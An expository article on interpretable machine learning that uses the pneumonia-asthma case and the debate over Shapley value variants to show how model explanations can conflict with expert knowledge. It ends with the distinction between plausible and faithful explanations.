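# Expert knowledge versus patterns in data when explaining machine learning models

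## What a model explanation is, and how it can conflict with expert knowledge

A machine learning model is a program that makes predictions using patterns learned from past examples, not rules written by hand. An explanation of a model describes which pieces of information drove its predictions, and in which direction. Engineers use explanations to find faults before a model goes into service, and scientists use them to learn about the subject the data describe. Specialists in that subject usually have their own views about which information should matter, and sometimes the explanation contradicts them. Either the explanation or the specialists can be wrong, because data reflect how people collected them and specialists are sometimes mistaken about their own field.

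### The asthma rule

The best-known conflict of this kind comes from American hospital records. In the mid-1990s, a research project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the methods tested was a rule learner, a program that searches records for if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example that a patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the program also produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, even though doctors consider asthma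 a serious risk factor.

The pattern was nonetheless in the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A model trained only on patients' clinical findings and outcomes will therefore rate asthmatics as low-risk. If a hospital used that model to decide admissions, it would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

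*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the larger of the project's two datasets. It covers 14,199 adult inpatients with pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11% of the patients died. The source database held more than 250 findings per patient, and clinical experts picked 46 that they knew or suspected were related to death. The team fitted its models to data from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

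Caruana and colleagues used the same split two decades later. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who lived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) | 0.843 |
| Random forests (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
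| LogitBoost (decision trees added one after another) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 |

The most accurate of the 1990s models was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of numerical weights. On these patients it beat logistic regression by about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues also cite a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, from the project's other dataset. That dataset, described by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, had 2,287 patients and a broader outcome that included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The gap is partly due to an odd drop in logistic regression's score, which had been 0.829 with half as many training cases. On the 14,199 patients, the team gave up little accuracy by preferring a simpler model. The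 1997 comparison of eight models supports this, because the share of patients who died among those each model predicted would survive differed by less than one percentage point.

The team still chose logistic regression, only partly because of asthma. It knew several ways to fix the network, such as retraining it without asthmatics or dropping the asthma feature, but it worried about faults it had not found. The researchers gave the example of pregnant women with pneumonia, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear low-risk in the records. Nobody could have found such a pattern by inspecting the network's weights. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but there the pattern was a single coefficient, which a person could see and change from negative to zero or positive.

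### How the additive model makes its terms visible

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues no longer had to choose between a readable model and an accurate one. They used a generalized additive model, a type of model that statisticians devised in the 1980s, and extended it with pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts that probability into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature xⱼ, and its height at a patient's value is the number of points that feature adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two features jointly and can be viewed as a heat map.

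Logistic regression is the special case of an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. Other additive models allow the curves to bend. The curve for age, for example, stays flat up to about 50, rises slowly to the mid-sixties, then rises quickly until about 90. For logistic regression, the 1990s experts had divided age by hand into ten ranges, and had done the same kind of division for the other continuous measurements. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of the raw values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

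The fitting procedure first finds the best set of single-feature curves. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could account for, and keeps the best few. For pneumonia it kept ten, for a total of 56 terms.

For example, if the baseline risk is near 10%, β₀ is about −2.2. For an 86-year-old patient, the age curve adds roughly 0.35. If every other term is zero, the total is −1.85, which converts to a risk of about 14%. For a patient under 50, the curve subtracts 0.27, which gives a risk of about 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, enough on its own to raise the baseline patient's risk to about 23%.

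The asthma term was negative, as it had been in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting a term doesn't bias the overall level of the predictions, because the method shifts every term so that its average over the training patients is zero.

The plots also showed patterns that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the reason was that such patients get care earlier and more aggressively, and they made any repair depend on further investigation. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the dataset contained no recorded heart rates in that range. The hospitals' coding scheme had entered every normal or unmeasured rate as zero, which covered 91% of patients. In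 an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana estimated that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose.

### The vocabulary of explanation

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a patient's age or whether the patient has asthma. The prediction is the model's output, in this case a probability of death. A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. Caruana and colleagues give an example from a second model, which predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. For a patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the largest contributions came from the total number of past inpatient stays (0.31 points) and the number in the last twelve months (0.30).

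Those numbers are the model's own terms. Logistic regression, short rule lists and additive models are directly readable in this sense, because a person can inspect the quantities that produce the prediction. A neural network has no terms that can be read this way, so its users turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training. One such procedure shuffles the values of a single feature among the patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Post hoc methods produce estimates, and different methods can explain the same model differently. *Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models* (2024) found this when it applied several of them to one network.

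Confounding occurs when a third factor produces a misleading link between a feature and an outcome. In the pneumonia records, according to the doctors, that factor was treatment. Epidemiologists often reserve the term for a factor that influences both the feature and the outcome, and would call treatment a mediator here because asthma itself prompts it. Writers on machine learning tend to use the wider sense. Either way, the number attached to asthma mixes the effect of the disease with the effect of the care.

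Domain knowledge is what specialists believe about their field independently of the dataset at hand. A model can contradict some forms of this knowledge more precisely than others.

- A causal claim states what brings about what. The doctors' belief that asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous is one.
- A physical law rules some outputs out altogether. Matter is conserved, so a model of a chemical process that predicts more product than the ingredients can supply is wrong, however well it scores on test data.
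- A direction of effect fixes only whether risk should go up or down. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, ought to push the risk of death steadily upwards. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) fitted additive models to the same 1989 pneumonia database and found a curve with jumps and reversals, which it attributes to treatments that doctors start at particular thresholds.
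- A relevance judgement picks out the features that deserve attention at all, as the clinicians did when they chose 46 findings from more than 250.

Asthma was among those 46, so it mattered to a patient's chances according to both the experts and the models. They differed only on whether it improved or worsened those chances.

### Four questions inside one disagreement

A doctor who says the asthma rule is wrong could mean that the model doesn't use it, that it isn't true of the world, that the model shouldn't use it for its task, or that a reader of the explanation won't accept it. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and the answer for the asthma rule is not the same for all four.

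The rule correctly describes what the additive model uses, since that model has a negative asthma term that anyone can look up. It is less certain that the rule describes the neural network. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that the network must have learned the pattern because the less accurate rule learner had. That is likely, but it is an inference from one model to another. Medical knowledge cannot confirm it, because knowing about asthma does not tell a doctor what a particular network's weights are.

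The rule can be read as a claim about how often asthmatic inpatients die, and in that sense it has held up in much larger datasets. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, used records of every hospital stay in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010 and matched 2,700 asthmatics who had pneumonia with patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease. In-hospital mortality was 1.4% for the asthmatics and 4.8% for their controls. Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease also died slightly less often than their controls (5.8% against 6.7%), which fits the lung-disease term that Caruana and colleagues had found suspicious. However, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found similar mortality in asthmatics and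 other patients.

The reason for the pattern is much less settled than most accounts suggest. The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact. But in Caruana's account of the meeting where the doctors first heard the rule, they thought it over and said that asthmatics were "probably" admitted at once, and possibly to intensive care. This was an informed guess, and later evidence does not fit part of it well. Zein and Erzurum, in *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, compared 23,386 asthmatics with 203,603 other patients in American hospitals in 2012, all with pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. According to Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017), the asthmatics' odds of dying in hospital were 0.41 times those of the others, yet they went to intensive care less often (odds ratio 0.80). *Association between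 comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021) studied patients with severe sepsis who were all already in intensive care, and found a lower risk of death within 28 days for those with stable asthma (hazard ratio 0.65), but not for those having an asthma attack.

Hospitals of the 1980s may have worked differently, and neither of those two studies looked at pneumonia alone, so the original explanation could still be right for the original patients. Dusemund and colleagues list four alternatives: inhaled steroids, a different immune response, patients who seek help sooner, and doctors who admit asthmatics with milder infections. Admitting milder cases would make asthmatics in hospital look robust even if their treatment were no better than anyone else's. To check whether closely watched patients do better because they get help earlier, the Swiss team looked at people with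 heart failure, whom doctors also watch closely. The heart failure patients died more often than their controls (12.5% against 9.4%), which is evidence against early attention being the full explanation, though the team calls this evidence indirect.

What the model ought to use turns on the decision it serves. Write x for a patient's findings. The hospital records allow an estimate of

P(death | x, usual hospital care),

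and for some purposes that is exactly the right quantity. Caruana's example is an insurer that wants to set prices and put money aside for the care of patients who will survive. Asthmatics under existing care do die less often, so the insurer's forecast is better with the asthma term in it. A doctor deciding whether to admit somebody needs a different quantity,

P(death | x, sent home),

and a database of inpatients contains no observations of it. The 1997 team knew this. Cooper and colleagues wrote down the assumption that would connect the two: a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had given the same warning two years earlier. A trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random would have measured both quantities, but Cooper and colleagues judged it unethical, since some severely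 ill people would have ended up at home. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) accordingly treats the affair as a model applied to the wrong question, and complains that later retellings overlooked the assumption the original researchers had stated.

This verdict does not depend on how the medical dispute is resolved. Even if inhaled steroids turn out to explain the low death rate, the records would still contain nothing about asthmatics whom doctors sent home, so the rule would still be unsafe as a guide to admission. Choosing a repair is harder. Deleting the asthma term gives asthmatics a neutral score on that feature, while changing it to show higher risk requires accepting the doctors' causal claim and choosing a number that the inpatient data cannot supply.

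Readers judge an explanation by their own standards, which may not match any of the tests above. *Diverse Explanations* describes what different people expect from a model of metallic nanoparticles: a developer wants the importance of a feature to depend only on the model and the data, a materials scientist expects structural features to matter most, and a manufacturer hopes for features that are cheap to control. The same ranking could satisfy one of them and look wrong to another. In the pneumonia project, the asthma rule looked absurd to everyone at first, but the doctors accepted it as a probable pattern in the data once they had thought of a reason for it. The model and the records had not changed, and nobody at the meeting had yet checked the reason.

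## Explaining the model, the data or the world

Shapley values are among the most popular post hoc explanations for models that people cannot interpret directly, such as the pneumonia project's neural network. They come in several versions. For the same model and patient, one version can give a feature no credit while another gives it most of the credit. An expert who calls the result wrong may therefore be objecting only to the choice of version, not to the model or the data.

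### How a Shapley value divides a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. When the method is applied to a model, the features are the members, and the sum to divide is the gap between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Imagine a program that reveals the features of the case one at a time. At each step the expected prediction moves, and the newly revealed feature gets credit for the move. The size of the move depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

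φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that excludes feature i, and the sum runs over all such sets. The function v(S) is the expected prediction when the program has revealed only the features in S, so the term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature i is also revealed. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

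Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties. The credits add up to the whole gap. Two features that always make the same difference to v get equal credit. A feature that never makes a difference to v gets no credit. If v is the sum of two other functions, each feature's credit for v is the sum of its credits for those two functions.

All four properties concern v, and none of them mentions the model. A model needs a value for every input, so before anyone can compute v(S) they have to decide what to put in place of the features that are still hidden. There are two usual choices:

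Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Observational: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x_S is the case's own values of the revealed features, and X_R is random values of the remaining ones. Suppose the program has revealed only that a patient is 86. The interventional version fills in blood pressure and the other features from patients of all ages, which breaks their correlations with age. The observational version keeps those correlations by taking the missing values from other 86-year-olds. Many papers call interventional values "marginal" or "off-manifold", and observational values "conditional" or "on-manifold". If the features are statistically independent, the two versions give identical credits.

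### One prediction, three sets of credits

A simple example is a model with two inputs, A and B, whose output equals A and does not depend on B. The inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so the average value of A among cases with B = 1 is 0.8. The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. Its prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between A and B.

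| Revealed features | v, interventional | v, observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the row for B alone. Under the interventional version, learning B leaves the expected prediction at 0, because the program still draws A from the whole population. A gets 1 point whether it comes first or second, and B gets 0.

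Under the observational version, the order matters. If A comes first, it gets 1 and B gets 0. If B comes first, it gets 0.8, because B = 1 makes a high A likely, and A gets the remaining 0.2. Averaged over the two orders, A gets (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6 and B gets (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4.

Now suppose that experts say B causes A. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposed using such knowledge by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. B then always comes first and gets a credit of 0.8, while A gets 0.2, even though A is the only feature the model uses.

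*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) works through the general form of this example and suggests bicycle rentals as an illustration, where B is the season, A is the temperature, and the model predicts rentals from temperature alone. A programmer would be right to say that the season plays no part in the calculation, but a transport planner would also be right to say that the season drives rentals, and would probably find the credits of 1 and 0 absurd. They could disagree about which explanation is correct while agreeing about the model, the records and the weather.

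### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The dispute began with an approximation in SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created SHAP in 2017, defined credit in the observational way. Observational values are hard to compute, so the software approximated them by treating the features as independent, which yields interventional values. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

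Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as a patient's real age, from the number that somebody enters into the program. Ageing changes a patient's blood pressure, but entering a different age doesn't change the blood pressure input. The inputs cause the program's output regardless of how the things they measure affect one another, so an input's influence is found by setting only that input and letting the others vary as they normally would.

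Janzing and colleagues' simplest example has two yes-or-no features that are always equal, and a model that outputs the first. The observational version gives both features the same credit, plus or minus a quarter of a point, although the model doesn't use the second. They also ran simulations with linear models and found that interventional values were much closer than observational ones to the true contributions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value. Observational values could match the true contributions only when they equaled the interventional ones.

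Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turned the intuition into a rule called Dummy, which requires zero credit for any feature that never changes the model's output. Shapley had already proved a similar property, but for v rather than for the model f. Observational v depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature can change v without ever changing the output of f. They showed the effect on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. The fitting method had reduced seven of the weights to zero, yet all seven features received credit under observational v.

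They also found a practical fault. If no two patients share an exact measurement, the first feature revealed identifies the patient and receives all the credit. Averaged over the orders, every feature then gets the same amount, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to give sex and body mass index identical credit. Analysts can avoid this by averaging over similar patients, but the credits then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

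Giving credit to a feature that a model doesn't use could sometimes be useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but observational values still gave it credit because it is correlated with features that the model does use. If the omitted feature had been race, an auditor would want to know that the model could reconstruct it from other information, although Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary check of correlations can also find such stand-ins. Sundararajan and Najmi worried instead that an auditor would wrongly accuse a model of using a feature that it ignores. Both concerns are reasonable, because an auditor may want to know either whether the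 model uses a feature directly or whether its predictions carry information about that feature.

The main objection to interventional values is that calculating them involves running the model on impossible inputs. In Frye and colleagues' example from American census records, the calculation can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. In the two-feature example, setting B to 1 while drawing A from the whole population produces cases such as A = −1 with B = 1. Among real cases with B = 1, a value that low lies three standard deviations below the average. Such inputs do no harm when the model is a simple formula, but a neural network's output for a kind of person absent from its training data can be almost arbitrary, and interventional values include that output.

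Suppose that features A and B are always equal. A model that outputs A then makes the same predictions as a model that outputs B. Interventional values give all the credit to A in the first model and all of it to B in the second, while observational values split it equally in both. The difference between the models has no practical consequence as long as the features stay equal, but it becomes important if a sensor for B breaks or someone learns to manipulate A. Observational values would not have revealed this difference beforehand.

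*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so unrealistic inputs count for little. A feature is guaranteed zero credit only if it affects neither the output nor how likely the input is. The credits now add up to a difference between density-weighted predictions instead of a difference between the predictions themselves, which makes them harder to explain to a patient or a loan applicant.

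### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Interventional values are "true to the model" and observational values are "true to the data", so the choice depends on what somebody wants to find out. The paper illustrates this with two experiments.

The first concerns people who want to know why a bank refused them a loan. The team used records from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between private individuals, to train a logistic regression that predicts who will fail to repay. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. For each ranking, they reset the top feature to its average, then the next, up to ten features, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell after each step. Resetting features in the interventional order lowered the predicted risk far more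 than using the observational order.

The result was almost inevitable, because in logistic regression, resetting a feature to its average changes the log odds by the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is also the interventional value. Ranking by that number guarantees the largest possible drop at each step. Still, the experiment gives a concrete example of the problem with the other ranking, which is that an applicant gains nothing by improving a feature the bank's model ignores. It does not show that the advice is practical, because the features included age, which applicants cannot change, and in real life changing one feature often changes others.

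The second experiment concerns biologists who want to know which genes influence the response to a drug and care little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes influenced it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of their activity plus random noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets most of its weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of the credit each received.

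Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than chance would, and at each position in the list the observational ranking had found more than the interventional one. The difference arises because many genes rise and fall together. Several different models can therefore fit almost equally well, and the lasso tends to keep one gene from each correlated group, sometimes the wrong one. Interventional values give the discarded gene no credit, while observational values give it some because it is correlated with the gene that the lasso kept. A biologist may therefore be right that the model has missed an important gene, even when the interventional explanation describes the model correctly.

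The team also fitted an elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated features, and computed interventional values for it. At least for linear models, this change of model recovered the causal genes about as well as switching to observational values did. It took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Observational values don't test causation, because they spread credit to any gene that is correlated with a useful one, including genes that do nothing. They did well in the gene experiment because, when the next step is a laboratory test, including a few extra candidates does less harm than missing a real one. They would be a poor basis for claiming that one specific gene causes resistance to a drug.

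### When experts supply the causes

Correlations alone do not show which features cause which, so a version of the Shapley value that accounts for causes needs that information from another source. In the asymmetric method, experts supply it as a partial ordering of the features. Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before education, marital status, occupation and the other features. Sex had a fairly small share of the credit under the ordinary Shapley value and the largest share of any feature under the asymmetric one. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and placing it before them gives it the credit for that information.

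The order of the features can strongly affect their values by itself. Another experiment used a network trained to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot, so no part of it was systematically more informative than another, and ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second. Asymmetric values, with earlier steps placed first, fell to about a hundredth of their starting size after 25 steps. These values correctly measure what each moment adds to the moments before it, but a neurologist would be wrong to conclude from them that seizures show up mainly at the start of a recording.

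Experts can also reverse the order in which features are revealed to ask about fairness. Frye and colleagues simulated a university that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, only because women applied more often to a competitive department. They revealed the department first and gender second. Gender then received no credit, which is correct if the choice of department is a legitimate reason for the difference. In a second simulation, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals by other men, and gender received some credit even though the department was revealed first. Deciding whether the choice of department is a legitimate reason requires a moral judgement, which can't be derived from the model or the data.

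Heskes and colleagues agree that causes matter but object to fixing the order. Their causal Shapley value keeps all the orders and changes v instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The notation do(…), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets the features from outside rather than observing them. If B causes A, setting B to 1 raises the expected value of A to 0.8. If A causes B, setting B doesn't change A, just as forcing a thermometer to read 30 degrees doesn't warm the room. Janzing and colleagues also set features from outside, but they set the program's inputs, whereas Heskes and colleagues set the things in the world that the inputs measure.

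The table applies their analysis to the model that outputs A. Each cell gives the credit for A and then for B.

| What experts believe | Interventional | Observational | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B causes A | 1 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| A causes B | 1 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 / 0 |
| A and B affect each other | 1 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 |

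Their example with real data uses bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and both days were about 13°C. Interventional values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values credited both, so they could reflect that 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues consider this the most natural explanation, citing psychological theories about how people compare events with what is normal. They did not test this on users and said that such studies were still necessary.

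They also found that asymmetric values can change sharply for no good reason. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent switches is on, symmetry gives each switch a quarter of a point when the output is 1. If someone declares that the first switch comes before the second, though neither affects the other, asymmetric values give the first switch 0 and the second half a point, while causal values still give each a quarter.

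All four rows of the table fit the data equally well, so records of A and B cannot show which row is true. If the experts are wrong, their error passes into the credits, and nothing in the calculation reveals it. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the method's benefits, and they advise having a specialist check each one. The inputs are now easy to supply. *shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package that computes asymmetric and causal values once the user enters a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also state which groups of features share a hidden cause. If experts enter their belief that B drives A and the explanation then gives B a large share, this agreement is not evidence that they were right.

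These values still describe the model in one respect. The program queries the real model throughout, and the credits always add up to the real prediction minus the average, so the experts can only move credit from one feature to another. But B's share in the first row reflects both the model and a theory about the world. Heskes and colleagues propose separating the two by dividing each credit into a direct part, which comes from entering the feature itself, and an indirect part, which comes through its influence on other features. B's 0.4 is entirely indirect. If a report gives both parts, the planner can see that the season matters and the programmer can see that the model doesn't use it.

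Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, go further from the model and towards the world. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on both:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 or 0, 15% of patients have it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the reading is 125. If the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, a healthy person's expected reading is 93, and the probability of diabetes is about 96%. If the patient ate 100 units, breakfast alone explains the reading, and the probability is below 0.01%. Observational Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as though it protected against diabetes.

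A doctor would reject that reading, and would be right about the world. However, any accurate model has to subtract something for a large breakfast, because otherwise it would diagnose diabetes in healthy people who had just eaten. Deleting the feature would make the model worse. Martin and Haufe change the calculation to set the other features from outside while observing the feature of interest, which gives carbohydrates zero credit. Zero correctly describes breakfast's effect on the risk of diabetes, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether the model needs the breakfast record.

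### When experts shape the synthetic cases

Experts can influence an explanation without supplying a causal diagram. Many methods explain a prediction by creating artificial cases similar to the real one, running the model on them and summarising the results. *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan et al., 2025) lets experts decide what those cases look like. It uses LORE, which explains predictions with if-then rules rather than Shapley values. LORE generates the artificial cases, records the model's prediction for each, fits a small decision tree to those predictions and takes a rule from the tree.

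The team added two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints remove impossible cases. For example, for a model that classifies the movements of 71 fishing vessels off north-western France, a vessel's minimum speed over three hours could not exceed its median speed. Soft constraints make LORE change the features that experts consider important more often. In practice, much of the knowledge behind these constraints came from data. The relationships between vessel features were too complicated for an expert to state, so the team extracted them from decision trees fitted to the training data. For a second model, which predicted levels of COVID-19 in Spanish provinces, the team estimated from past records how likely one weekly level was to follow another.

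The resulting explanations were much shorter. For one example vessel, the tree had 153 end points and nine features with randomly generated cases, but only 3 end points and two features with cases based on expert knowledge. For one COVID-19 prediction, it shrank from 136 end points and nine features to 2 end points and one feature. Cappuccio and colleagues could not confirm their hope that more realistic cases would also make the rules more accurate and meaningful. Some rules still made little epidemiological sense, which they attribute to LORE's search for the smallest set of conditions that separates the outcomes. They conclude that expert knowledge in the artificial cases is necessary but not sufficient.

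Even the gain in realism was uneven. By one distance measure, the constrained vessels were much closer to the training data than the random ones (13.6 against 111.9), but by a second measure they were further away. For COVID-19, the constrained examples were further away by both. The trees may also have been shorter simply because the constrained vessels lay very close to the original case, at an average distance of 2.2 compared with 119 for the random ones, and a small tree is enough to describe how a model behaves in a small region. None of these figures measures how often the tree's answers match the model's.

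Hard and soft constraints raise different doubts about whether the explanation still describes the model. Hard constraints remove impossible cases, which limits the explanation to situations that can occur. This is reasonable as long as the reader knows about it. Soft constraints, which make some features change more often than others, are riskier. If LORE hardly ever changes a feature, the tree is unlikely to show that the model relies on it. If doctors had marked asthma as unimportant before such a method explained the pneumonia network, few of the artificial patients would have differed in asthma. The explanation might then have missed the rule that alarmed everybody, because the doctors didn't expect the model to have that fault.

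### The state of the dispute in 2026

Researchers have not agreed on which version to use, or on which one is standard. In 2019, Frye and colleagues described interventional values as the standard practice, which they wanted to replace. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that observational values have become standard and does not consider interventional ones.

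*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the disagreement as permanent. Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 works, from a literature search that ended in April 2025, and concluded that every feature attribution rests on assumptions and that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until someone has stated the question. They recommend interventional values for finding faults in a model, and observational values for measuring how informative a feature is in the data as they are. They report that Janzing and colleagues want interventional values for almost every purpose, while the statisticians Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland prefer observational values for managing financial risk, because interventional values test models on combinations of feature values that never occur.

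The problem is not limited to Shapley values. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) compared attribution methods for neural networks and traced much of their disagreement to the baseline, the reference case against which a method measures a feature's contribution. One simulation added a feature with an average value of 2 directly to the outcome. The feature's average contribution was 2 when measured against zero, but zero when measured against the average case. An expert who knows that the feature matters could mistake the second result for an error.

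Two explanations can differ because they answer different questions, but an explanation can also answer its own question badly, for example when a program estimates observational values from too few similar patients. Stating the question doesn't fix that error but makes it possible to detect, and Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist of assumptions for researchers to report. These assumptions are easy to leave out. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, can fill in missing features either from a reference dataset or by following the splits in the trees, so two analysts can run the same software on the same model and patient and get different credits because of one setting.

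## Agreement with experts versus faithfulness to the model

Different methods can give an analyst conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that predicted diabetes for one patient. A method based on gradients ranked a family-history score first. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the patient, treated body mass index as evidence for diabetes. A doctor would probably prefer LIME's answer, since excess weight is a known risk factor. But that medical fact doesn't show how the network used body mass index, which is what the analyst wants to know.

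*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have one without the other. In the paper's example, a model has a component that writes a justification for each prediction, trained on justifications that people wrote. Its justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the confusion dangerous in court, where a judge might trust a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

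### Scoring two explanations of one sentence

The usual measures come from text classification, where the features are words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, and proposed scores for both properties. An invented radiology note shows how the scores work:

*Portable scan shows dense shadow in left lung*

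A model reads a note that includes the phrases "Portable scan" and "shadow in left lung", and gives a 0.90 probability of pneumonia. An expert marks the shadow as the reason for that answer. But suppose the model has learned that hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds, and relies mostly on "Portable scan". An explanation method that highlights "shadow in left lung" would then agree with the expert, while one that highlights "Portable scan" would be more faithful to the model.

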